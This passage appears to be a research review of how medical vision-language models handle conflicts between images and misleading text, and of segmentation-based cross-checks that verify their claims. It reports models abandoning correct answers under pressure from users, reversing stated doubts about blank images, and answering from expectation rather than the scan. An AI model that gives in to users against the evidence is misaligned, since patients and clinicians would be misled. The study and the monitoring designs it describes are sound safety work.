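Grounding is how much an answer depends on the relevant part of the image. In *To Agree or To Be Right?* (March 2026), Aranya and Desai found signs that better-grounded models hold their answers less firmly. They tested six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,151 medical questions, then sent a single message claiming that a senior radiologist, a panel of five radiologists or an official guideline supported a wrong answer.

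To estimate how prone a model was to unsupported answers, they blurred each image slightly and then heavily. Let ℓ_weak and ℓ_dist be the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens for the two versions. The hallucination score is

L-VASE = H(softmax(1.5 ℓ_weak − 0.5 ℓ_dist)),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. A low score is meant to indicate good grounding. The sycophancy score, CCS, counts each abandoned answer in proportion to the model's initial confidence in it. The table shows results on the VQA-RAD questions.

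| Model | L-VASE | Answers kept under pressure | Average confidence | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.309 | 0.0% | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| MedGemma | 0.492 | 2.7% | 0.943 | 0.918 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.626 | 13.9% | 0.786 | 0.675 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.663 | 5.0% | 0.602 | 0.575 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | 0.711 | 30.3% | 0.833 | 0.554 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.944 | 0.6% | 0.755 | 0.751 |

Across the six models and three datasets, lower hallucination scores tended to accompany higher sycophancy scores (rank correlation −0.53, p = 0.023). But the 18 results are not independent, because each model contributed three. When Aranya and Desai averaged the results for each model, the correlation was −0.49 and not statistically significant.

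The scoring may also create part of the tradeoff. If a model always gives in, its CCS equals its average confidence, as the Qwen3-VL-8B row shows. Confident models tend to have low entropy, so high confidence can lead to both a good L-VASE score and a bad CCS. LLaVA-1.5 doesn't fit the pattern, because it had the worst hallucination score and still gave in almost every time.

Aranya and Desai suggest that training a model to follow instructions makes it both more accurate and more obedient. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their results do show that a good grounding score is not evidence that a model will resist pressure from users.

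The flip rates also depend heavily on the test. Qwen3-VL-8B flipped every time in Aranya and Desai's test but only 54.1% of the time in Ahmed and colleagues' study, even though both used VQA-RAD and Ahmed's scripted user could object up to ten times. Aranya and Desai included open-ended questions and used different prompts, which may explain the difference.

### What a model's stated doubts are worth

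In the undisclosed conversations with a prescription, the models in Ahmed and colleagues' study abandoned 2,609 correct answers. The study's counts imply that the model never rejected the document in at least 79% of these cases. A hospital safeguard that relied on the model to object when a user's claim conflicted with the scan would therefore have missed most of these errors.

In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave an unnamed frontier model 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam, each with either its real image or a blank white one. The instructions allowed the model to decline if it could not use the image. In its first reply, it noted the problem with 35 of the 60 blank images, but still answered confidently in 29 of those 35 cases. When it did decline, it answered once the user pushed back.

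The model was also not consistently less likely to change its answers when it had a real image instead of a blank one. When the user claimed that three specialists disagreed, it changed 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. When the user only asked whether it was sure, it changed 62.5% and 51.8%, respectively. Challenging an answer therefore doesn't reveal whether it came from the image.

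In one case, the model correctly reported that an electrocardiogram (a heart tracing) was blank. When asked to reconsider, it described an irregular heartbeat. Two turns later, it wrote that it had tried to see something that perhaps was not there, then gave another answer. It changed its answer at each of ten turns.

Stated doubts are still useful if software outside the conversation acts on them. A program that stopped at the first mention of a missing image would have caught 35 of the 60 blank images, whatever the user said next. Software could also save the model's first answer and alert a person if it changes without a new image. This would catch every flip from a correct answer, but it would also flag valid corrections. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation after pushback and corrected its mistake. A person, or a separate check with access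 to the image but not to the user's argument, would still have to decide which answer the scan supports.

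## Why text can outweigh the image inside the model

A VLM may follow false text because it copies from the prompt, because the text gives it stronger evidence than the image does, or because it answers from expectation and makes little use of the image. More than one of these causes can apply to the same model, and they call for different remedies. For example, a sharper scan would give the model stronger visual evidence but might do little to reduce copying.

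Some of the evidence is causal, because researchers changed part of a model or its input and measured the effect on its answers. The rest is correlational, because they only recorded what happened inside the model when it answered correctly or incorrectly. Experiments on the inner workings of VLMs have mostly used everyday images, while experiments with medical scans have mostly changed the input and recorded the answers.

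### Copying from the prompt

A language model processes tokens in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token i, a head gives every token j up to that point a weight a_ij. The weights add up to 1, and the head computes

h_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j,

where v_j is a vector of information about token j. The layer combines the results of all its heads and adds them to token i's own vector. Suppose a user asks how large a pneumothorax is. One head might carry information from the word "pneumothorax" to the place where the model is about to write its answer, while another carries information from the image tokens.

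Researchers can study what a head does by disabling it and seeing how the answers change, which is called ablation. One version, mean ablation, replaces the head's output at every token with its average over all tokens. If the outputs at three tokens were 1, 4 and 1, all three would become 2. The average stays the same, but the head's output no longer carries information about any particular token.

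Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used mean ablation on three models with about 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. The images were everyday pictures of countable objects, not medical scans. The researchers kept only the images in which the model counted the objects correctly, then asked it to describe one to five more objects than were there, for example four waterlilies when there were three. These prompts contain the same kind of false premise as a request for the size of a pneumothorax that isn't there.

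When an image showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but in about 20% to 40% of cases they gave the wrong number from the prompt, mostly when it was only one too high. Above four objects, they followed the prompt 80% to 90% of the time, however large the error. One model described 59 cats in a picture of nine.

The models had counted these same objects correctly when asked directly, so they could detect them. But they were less certain of larger numbers, and uncertainty correlated with following the prompt, at 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and only 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. Some other feature of crowded pictures could also explain this correlation.

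The causal evidence comes from ablations in which the researchers disabled one head at a time and ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the prompted number to the true one. They then disabled the top three heads together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten together in each of the other models. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

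| Model | Follows prompt, all heads on | Follows prompt, random heads off | Follows prompt, top heads off | True number, all heads on | True number, top heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Accuracy on the plain counting question barely changed in two of the models and rose by 4 points in LLaVA-OneVision. A few heads therefore caused most of the errors, and the models could count without them.

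Rudman and colleagues chose the heads for their effect on counting, so a different task is a fairer test. They disabled the same heads and gave the models prompts that described an object in a false colour, such as a purple banana. The share of answers that followed the prompt fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

The most influential head in each model was in the first layer, before the model has done much to combine text and image. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different image encoders but share a language model, Qwen2, and the same two heads ranked highest in both. The copying therefore probably comes from the language model rather than from how developers attached images to it.

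The format of the answers also suggests copying from the prompt. The prompts always gave the number as a digit. Janus-Pro used a digit in 44% of its answers, nearly all of them wrong, but in only 3% after ablation. Misjudging the number would not by itself explain why the answers matched the prompt's format. However, literal copying doesn't explain every error, because LLaVA-OneVision wrote most of its wrong numbers as words.

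How these heads produce the errors is still unclear. Their attention weights showed no consistent pattern. The top head in Janus-Pro attended almost entirely to image tokens, so one could easily mistake it for a head that helps the model use the image.

Ablation is also not ready for hospital use. Disabling ten heads in Qwen2-VL instead of three reduced the share of corrected answers from 67% to 3%, apparently because it disrupted the model's ability to write normal answers. The ablated models could still repeat a sentence on request, but the study did not test whether they could still use true information in a prompt, which a medical model must be able to do.

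### Weighing text against image

A model could also follow false text without any copying, if it treated both sources as evidence and the text was more convincing. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, propose a rule for how this works. They paired each question with an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. They then measured the model's preference as

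s_J = log [P(text's answer) / P(image's answer)].

A positive score means that the model prefers the text's answer. According to their rule,

s_J = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π_0.

Here π_0 is the model's preference given only the question. The text evidence, e_T, is how far adding the passage without the image shifts that preference, and the image evidence, e_V, is how far adding the image without the passage shifts it. The weights β_T and β_V measure how much each kind of evidence counts when the model receives both. The weights are fixed for a given model and dataset, while the evidence varies between examples.

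For example, Qwen3.5-4B answered questions about real-world scenes, such as the colour of a traffic light. Its average text evidence was 4.768, its average image evidence was −1.653 and its average starting preference was −0.102. The fitted weights were 0.477 for text and 0.707 for images, so

s_J = 0.477 × 4.768 + 0.707 × (−1.653) − 0.102 ≈ 1.00.

This gives the text's answer a probability of about 73%. The model gave image evidence about 1.5 times as much weight as text evidence, but the text evidence was nearly three times as strong. The image evidence would have had to be almost twice as strong as it was to produce a tie. A model can therefore follow the text most of the time even if it is biased towards images.

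In all four main models tested, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence. This is unsurprising, because the passage stated its answer while the model had to interpret the image. The models differed more in how they weighted the two sources. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash favoured images on all three datasets, Qwen2.5-VL-3B mostly favoured text, and Gemma 3 4B was close to neutral.

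To test the rule, Barua and colleagues blurred the images and replaced words in the passages with random ones. They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was damaged, then predicted the model's preferences on new examples where both were. The rule explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma 3 4B. A simpler rule, that the model follows whichever source makes it more confident, did much worse. When the researchers instead blacked out pixels and weakened the claims in the passages, the original weights worked almost as well as newly fitted ones.

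These experiments show that the quality of the text and the image causally affects which one the model follows. They don't show how the model combines them. The copying heads could be one way that text evidence enters the calculation, so the two explanations are compatible. The rule would also help explain why the models in the counting study tended to follow the prompt when they were less sure of the number.

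Barua and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters on documents and photographs, so it is uncertain whether the rule holds for medical scans. The rule would fit the swapped-report test, in which GPT-5 did better with the text alone than with the X-ray alone. If it holds, even a model that weighted both sources equally would tend to follow a false report.

The rule also implies that artifacts make misleading text more effective. Blur weakens the image evidence, so a false sentence that doesn't change a model's answer on a sharp scan might change it on a blurred one. On document images, blurring by a radius of just two pixels switched Qwen3.5-4B from the answer in the image to the answer in the text. Fine print is unusually sensitive to blur, but some medical findings are too, such as the thin edge of a small pneumothorax.

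### Attention spread over many image tokens

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, offer a different account, which depends on how many tokens an image takes up. Their measure, the Modality Dominance Index (MDI), compares the average attention that a text token and an image token receive:

MDI = (A_T / n_T) / (A_O / n_O),

where A_T and A_O are the total attention on text and image tokens, and n_T and n_O are the numbers of those tokens. Suppose that 100 text tokens and 1,000 image tokens each receive half of a model's attention. The MDI is then 10, although the model attends to the text and the image equally.

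On exam questions with images, the MDI of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 2.3 in the first two layers to 33.1 in the last two. The image tokens together still received 54% of the attention on the input in those last two layers, but each one received very little because there were about 3,600 of them, compared with about 120 text tokens.

Wu and colleagues argue that many image tokens are redundant, which dilutes the model's attention to each. They tested this by changing the number of tokens. Repeating the audio tokens ten times in a model that takes sound and text raised its MDI from 1.2 to 8.7. Removing 90% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered its MDI from 15.6 to about 3.5. The number of tokens therefore affects the index.

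The effect of uneven attention on the answers is much less clear. When the researchers kept the most informative tenth of the image tokens, accuracy rose only from 33.2% to 33.7%. When they kept a random tenth, it fell to 30.3%, although the MDI was about the same. If uneven attention caused many of the errors, removing most of the imbalance should have helped more.

They also divided the questions into five groups by MDI. In the highest-MDI group, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30% with the image and 10% without it. In the lowest, it scored 15% with the image and 20% without it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model neglects images when it needs them most. But the image helped most on the questions where its tokens received relatively little attention, so the index may be a poor measure of how much a model uses an image. The comparison is correlational, and they describe the index as diagnostic,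 not causal.

The exam questions also didn't pair images with false text, so the study can't show that uneven attention makes models follow false text. Token counts don't easily explain the results of Barua and colleagues, who resized every image to about the same number of pixels. Blurring an image or blacking out its pixels moved the models towards the text without reducing the number of tokens. Weaker evidence in the image explains that shift better, though diluted attention could be one reason a model extracts weak evidence from an image.

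### Swapping and covering chest X-rays

A model may also base its answer on the question or on what such scans usually show, rather than on the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, an audit of eight open-weight systems: five VLMs, two language models that received only the question, and one image classifier that received no text.

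The researchers asked whether X-rays showed particular findings, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. The correct answer stayed the same in one version of the swap and reversed in the other. A model that read every X-ray correctly would keep all its answers in the first version and change all of them in the second.

For 452 questions, they also covered the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. As a control, they covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the matching spot on the other side of the chest. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that changed.

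| System | X-ray swapped, same correct answer | X-ray swapped, opposite correct answer | Finding covered | Other area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | too few cases | too few cases |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
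| Image classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 6.3% | 2.8% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed, so its changes did not depend on the finding. The other three VLMs used the image, but they left about half of their initially correct answers unchanged when a new X-ray made the opposite answer correct.

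This is causal evidence from medical images, but it doesn't prove that text was responsible. A model may keep its answer because it examined the new X-ray and misread it. The image classifier, which had no text to follow, also kept about 40% of its answers. The results also varied by medical finding. The four systems that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but three of them changed only 2% to 6% of their correct answers about atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

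The effect of covering the finding is also hard to interpret without a human comparison. Two radiologists took the same test on 100 X-rays with a finding. Covering the marked area changed only 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of the other's, since the rest of an X-ray can still contain evidence. The three VLMs that used the image changed 21% to 28% of theirs on the same set. A model that keeps its answer when the finding is covered may therefore still have used the image. The radiologists were much more accurate overall, scoring 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 X-rays, compared with 50% to 73% for the eight systems.

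Ordinary accuracy scores can hide a complete lack of image use. A text-only version of MedGemma 27B scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, more than LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small 4, which received the X-rays. On the 452 questions where the finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it said "yes" to nearly everything. Stated probabilities didn't reveal the problem either. MedGemma 1.5 4B gave an average probability of 95.0% to correct answers that changed when the finding was covered, and 99.7% to those that didn't.

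### Erasing the lesion

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used software to replace each lesion with a plausible continuation of the surrounding tissue. This change is more precise than swapping the X-ray, which alters more than the finding, or using a black rectangle, which looks unnatural. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact.

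The test covered nine commercial models and 219 images with lesions, from colonoscopy, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. It also included 288 unedited images without lesions. The evidence sensitivity gap in the table is

ESG = P(denied | lesion erased) − P(denied | control edit),

where "denied" means that the model said the finding was absent or declined to decide. It would be 1 for a perfect reader, and 0 for a model that responded to both edits in the same way.

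| Model | Correct on images with lesions | Reported the finding after erasure | Reported a finding on lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
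| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |

The problem therefore affects recent commercial models as well as small open ones. The models differed by less than 6 points in accuracy on images with lesions, but by about 20 points in how often they reported a lesion that the software had erased. A hospital that compared them only on ordinary images would miss most of that difference.

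Some of these reports may have been correct, because the software did not always remove every sign of the lesion. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist checked 36 of the erasures without knowing which images had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 erasures they accepted, the nine models reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). Imperfect editing therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, though 20 images are too few for a precise estimate.

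The question alone did not produce these answers. When Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 of the images with plain grey, none of the models' answers reported a finding, and all of them requested a better image. Something left in the edited picture must have contributed, such as the surrounding tissue, a visible instrument or traces of the lesion, so the expectation can come from the image as well as from the text. In the chest X-ray audit, the three VLMs that used the image also never answered "yes" to a question about a finding when the picture showed a cat.

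The wording of the question also mattered. In colonoscopy images, the models reported an average of 27% of erased polyps when asked about a polyp and 52% when asked about any abnormality. The two questions were paired with different images, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Cautionary prompts, worked examples and the highest reasoning setting did not solve the problem. Three of the models still reported erased findings in 37% to 66% of answers under every condition.

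The researchers also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with erased lesions and control edits. It reported only 9.6% of erased lesions and was correct on 84.9% of images with lesions. But it did no better than its base model on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, where both frames in a pair came from the same video and only one showed a polyp. It may have learned something specific to edited images. On a new set of images from other sources, it was correct on only 47.6% of those with lesions, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

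### Failing to see and failing to use what is seen

A model can answer wrongly because it never picked up the relevant detail, or because it picked it up but didn't use it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, tried to separate these failures using questions about documents, receipts and photographs. They measured how much attention each layer of a model paid to the part of each image that people had marked as containing the answer.

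Early layers attended mainly to the question. Deeper layers attended more to the marked part of the image than to the rest, even when the final answer was wrong. These findings are correlational, and a model that attends to the right place can still miss the relevant detail because the encoder may already have lost it.

The team then tested whether emphasizing the area the model attended to would improve its answers. They used about 100 examples to find the layers whose attention best located the evidence. For each new image, they turned those layers' attention into a score e between 0 and 1 for every pixel, then multiplied the pixel's brightness by 0.5 + 0.5e. This left the most attended areas unchanged and darkened the rest by up to half.

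Editing the images raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points across eight models, while telling the models to attend to the visual evidence changed it by less than 1 point in either direction. The largest gain, 11.1 points, was in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but it is weak evidence of what that model had seen because Liu and colleagues, for technical reasons, used attention from Qwen2.5-VL to edit the images for the LLaVA and InternVL models. The gains of 4.6 to 6.5 points in the Qwen and Gemma models are better evidence.

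These gains are causal evidence that the models had not made full use of the original images. The exact reason is unclear, because darkening the background also removes distractions. Most of the errors remained. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, so the edit cut its errors by just under a fifth.

None of these studies repeated the highlighting test on scans, but some medical results look like failures to use evidence. In the forged-prescription study, some models described a scan correctly but gave the opposite answer in the same reply. Highlighting may not protect a medical model from false text, since outlining the lesion did not do so in Park and Park's retinal test.

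A segmentation mask could help a VLM detect a finding by supplying details that its encoder lost. But if the VLM already had the right evidence and didn't use it, it might not use the mask either.

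## How a segmentation cross-check tests an answer

In a segmentation cross-check, ordinary software measures the mask, compares the result with the VLM's claim using a fixed rule, and sends disagreements to a person. This differs from giving the mask to the VLM, which would then determine how the mask is used.

### The procedure

Suppose a VLM describes a CT scan as follows: "There are two lesions in the liver. The larger measures 3 cm and is probably a metastasis" (a tumour that has spread from a cancer elsewhere). The check tests each claim separately.

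```
for each claim in split(answer):
    target, property, stated = parse(claim)
    if no label for target or no rule for property:
        result = ABSTAIN
    else:
        mask = segment(image, target)    # no question, claim or note
        if image or mask fails a quality check:
            result = ABSTAIN
        else if agrees(stated, measure(mask, property)):
            result = ACCEPT
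        else:
            result = FLAG
```

The software splits the answer because one sentence can combine claims that a mask can test with claims it can't. The method in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) breaks a response into short clinical phrases that someone could assess on the image. The liver answer contains four claims: there are lesions in the liver, there are two of them, the larger measures 3 cm, and it is a metastasis.

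The software must also record whether the text affirms each finding. *EliSeg* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B to sort the findings in a report into positive, negated, prior, uncertain and absent, where "absent" means that the sentence doesn't mention the finding. Only positive and negated findings are definite claims about the current scan. The sorting uses only the text, not the image or the segmentation model's output.

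Next, the software matches each claim to a mask. *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026) gives a language model written rules for this matching. A question about an organ's size needs the organ's mask, and a question about a lesion's existence, number or size needs a lesion mask. If there is no lesion mask, the language model must not use the organ's mask instead, because even a perfect outline of the liver is not evidence of a tumour inside it. The rules also forbid assuming that a general word such as "kidney" refers to both sides.

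The segmentation model then processes the image without the question, the user's opinion or the clinical note, so false text in the prompt can't change the mask. This is easiest with a model that labels a fixed list of structures, because it can process every scan the same way before anyone asks a question. A text-prompted model needs at least the name of the target, and prompting it with "lesion" only because the VLM reported one makes the test less independent.

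The check should also run without waiting for the VLM to request it. *X-Ragent* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray system, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, in which separate software supplies measurements whenever they are valid. The system answered 71.7% of 2,500 questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 71.0% when the VLM had to request the measurements, and to 70.8% without measurements. The differences are small (0.7 points is about 18 questions), but they suggest that the VLM often failed to request useful measurements.

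The software then measures the mask. Trinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Medical Diagnostics*, calculate volume in cubic centimetres as

V = N × d_x × d_y × d_z / 1000,

where N is the number of voxels in the mask and d_x, d_y and d_z are the dimensions of one voxel in millimetres. If the larger liver lesion covers 9,000 voxels of 0.8 by 0.8 by 2.5 mm, its volume is 14.4 cubic centimetres, about that of a ball 3 cm across. The VLM's size claim is therefore plausible.

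To measure lengths, *MedVision* (Yao, Zong and colleagues, 2025) fits an ellipse to the lesion's mask in a slice and measures the ellipse's long and short axes. It also draws a separate box around each cluster of pixels in a mask, ignoring clusters less than 10 pixels across in any dimension. Software could count lesions by counting these boxes, but the result can depend on the cutoff. If the liver mask contains two large clusters and a speck, the count is two or three depending on whether the speck meets the cutoff.

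Code should also make the final comparison, because it avoids errors that a model can make near the limit. In *CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026), tools measured the width of the heart relative to the chest, but Qwen3-VL-4B compared the ratio with the limit. It sometimes made mistakes when the two were close, for example by treating 0.51 as at least 0.55. For sizes, the rule also needs a tolerance set in advance, such as flagging a stated 3 cm if the measured length is below 2.4 cm or above 3.6 cm.

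A segmentation cross-check should sometimes abstain. *X-Ragent* withholds its measurements unless the X-ray is a standard back-to-front view and the masks pass a quality check. In one case, it withheld a heart-to-chest width ratio of 1.79, which would mean a heart nearly twice as wide as the chest. The software withheld measurements 31% of the time, and the system treats a missing measurement as unavailable, not as normal. A cross-check needs the same distinction, or a failed segmentation would count as agreement with the VLM.

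### Which claims a mask can test

| Claim | Example | Measurement | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | "There is a lesion in the liver" | Whether the lesion mask has enough voxels inside the liver mask | A segmentation model trained on that kind of lesion |
| Side | "The cyst is in the left kidney" | Overlap of the cyst mask with each kidney mask | The orientation of the scan |
| Position | "The mass is above the kidney" | Centres of the two masks | A margin for close calls |
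| Count | "There are two lesions" | Number of separate clusters | A minimum cluster size |
| Size | "It measures 3 cm" | Volume, or length of the fitted ellipse | The physical size of a pixel or voxel |

*Do Medical Vision Models Reason About Anatomy?* (2026) automatically generates questions of this kind from masks, covering position, symmetry, size, distance and counting. Masks can also show whether one structure lies inside another or touches it.

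An empty mask is weaker evidence than a filled one. If the VLM reports no liver lesion and the lesion mask is empty, the two agree, but the segmentation model may have missed a small lesion. The liver mask shows whether the scan included the liver at all.

VLMs often get these claims wrong. In *Lost in Volume*, Monon, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked eight VLMs that accept 3D scans 9,077 questions about where things were in chest CT scans. The models averaged 34.1%, with CT-Chat scoring highest at 43.7% and MedGemma 1.5 4B scoring 38.2%. Trinh and colleagues tested 24 VLMs on multiple-choice questions about direction, extent, volume and size comparisons, with answers calculated from masks. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.1% and the best model, HealthGPT-XL32, 62.4%.

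Giving a VLM a calculator doesn't make its lesion measurements accurate. Yao and colleagues trained a VLM to locate the ends of a lesion and calculate its size, and its estimates were off by an average of 26.0%. A version that used software for the calculation made no arithmetic errors, but its estimates were still off by 26.3% because it put the end points in the wrong places. The coordinates therefore have to come from a model that is better at locating the end points.

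A mask can't test most diagnoses or claims about causes. It can confirm that the liver lesion exists and is about 3 cm long, but a metastasis and a harmless growth can have the same outline. Similarly, the mask of a pale patch in the lung doesn't show whether an infection or inhaled food caused it.

Checking a claim that a lesion has grown requires an earlier scan. The report template in *An Agentic AI Workflow for Liver Lesion Segmentation and Structured Radiology Reporting* (2026) has fields for changes over time, but the study had no repeat scans to evaluate them. The system also flags any number in a draft report that has no source in the measurement file. This catches invented numbers, but it would miss a correctly copied measurement that came from an inaccurate mask.

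The exceptions are diagnoses that doctors define by a measurement. In *CARE-X*, the heart counts as enlarged if its width is at least 0.50 of the chest's on a back-to-front X-ray. The threshold is 0.55 on a front-to-back X-ray because that view makes the heart look bigger. A ratio of 0.51 is therefore abnormal only on a back-to-front X-ray. Because this is a ratio, the software can calculate it without the physical size of a pixel.

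The view should come from a reliable source. Ranjit and colleagues also tested for widening of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, using a different limit for each view. Specificity was 74.8% when Qwen3-VL-4B judged the view from the image and 99.5% when the researchers supplied the correct view.

These figures overstate how well the method diagnoses disease, because the correct labels came from the same kind of mask measurements. A fairer test used 122 CT-confirmed cases of aortic enlargement. Qwen3-VL-4B detected 79.5% from the X-ray alone, 83.6% when it also had an image with the masks drawn on it, and 94.3% with the measurement tools. All the patients had the condition, so the test can't measure how many false alarms the tools would cause.

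The drawback of such rules is their narrow coverage. *CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026) describes a system whose language model never receives the X-ray and relies entirely on measurements from rule-based tools. Manual review supported the measurements in 1,198 of 1,200 cases, but the tools cover only 12 diagnostic tasks, such as assessing heart size or whether the patient breathed in fully.

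### Comparing the positions of two organs

A system from Ulm and Munich applies the segmentation cross-check to one kind of claim, the relative position of two organs in a CT slice. It builds on an earlier study that found VLMs based their answers to such questions on typical anatomy.

In *Your other Left!* (August 2025), Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues asked four VLMs questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" They randomly rotated and flipped the slices so that normal anatomy didn't predict where organs appeared, and told the models to answer from the image. All four scored about 50%, about the same as guessing. The researchers then scored the left/right answers twice, once against the image and once against normal anatomy.

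| Model | Correct for the picture | Correct for normal anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral 12B | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 49.0% | 49.3% |

GPT-4o's answers mostly matched where the organs would be in a typical patient. This could be dangerous for patients whose organs are in unusual places, for example because of surgery or a tumour.

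A further test showed that the organ names were part of the problem. With a letter on each organ, GPT-4o scored about 60% when the question included the organ names and more than 85% when it mentioned only the letters, as in "Is the letter A below the letter B?" Llama 3.2 and Janus-Pro also had trouble with markers on a blank white background, so expectations about anatomy don't explain all of their errors.

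The newer system, from August 2026, takes the decision away from the VLM. Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification*, describe four stages:

1. A parser turns "Is the liver left of the spleen?" into (liver, left of, spleen). If the parser fails, a VLM does this.
2. The software matches both names to a list of 61 structures. If a name has no match, it returns an invalid result instead of guessing.
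3. A detector called YOLO draws a box around each organ, and the software keeps the most confident box for each.
4. Code compares the centres of the boxes. If the liver's centre is 180 pixels from the left edge and the spleen's is 390, the statement is true.

The team tested this on 938 questions from the earlier benchmark, using patients whose scans had not been in the detector's training data.

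| Model | VLM answers directly | VLM with the four stages |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 51.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.6% | 94.1% |

Each stage leaves a record, so Abel and colleagues could trace the 55 errors in the Qwen2-VL version. Imprecise boxes caused 28, organs that the detector missed caused 12, and mistakes in converting the question caused 15. Language therefore remained a source of error even though no language model chose the answer. The MedGemma version made about 24 more errors with the same detector and rule, so the extra errors probably also came from converting the question. A cross-check could abstain when the detector misses an organ, so that a person would review those 12 cases.

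This system uses boxes instead of masks. A box is enough for comparing positions, but it can't give an organ's volume or show whether a lesion lies inside the organ. Its centre can also be misleading because, for a C-shaped organ, it may fall in the gap. The reference answers came from the centres of masks drawn by TotalSegmentator, so the test measured agreement with that model. The test also used only structures at least 50 pixels apart, and organs that touch would probably cause more errors.

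A hospital version would also have to read the scan's orientation from the file, and abstain if the file didn't give it. The benchmark's questions were about the left and right of the picture, but in a radiology report "left" means the patient's left, which normally appears on the right of the image.

Abel and colleagues used their system to replace the VLM's answer, not to check it. Used as a cross-check, the system would flag any VLM answer that differed from its own. On yes/no questions, it would miss a VLM error only when its own answer was also wrong, because the two answers would then match. If their errors were independent, a system with 94.1% accuracy would catch about 94% of the VLM's errors and wrongly flag about 6% of its correct answers. Abel and colleagues did not test this, and their prompts contained no misleading opinions or notes.

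### What a flag is worth

How useful a flag is also depends on how often the VLM is wrong. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers if a check flags 80% of the wrong ones (sensitivity 0.80), passes 90% of the correct ones (specificity 0.90) and never abstains.

| | 200 answers wrong | 20 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Correct answers flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Total flags | 240 | 114 |
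| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 14% |
| Wrong answers missed | 40 | 4 |
| Error rate before the check | 20% | 2% |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 5.3% | 0.5% |

The check catches the same share of errors in both columns, but in the second it raises about six false alarms for each real error. If e is the VLM's error rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of flags that are right is

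s × e / (s × e + (1 − c) × (1 − e)).

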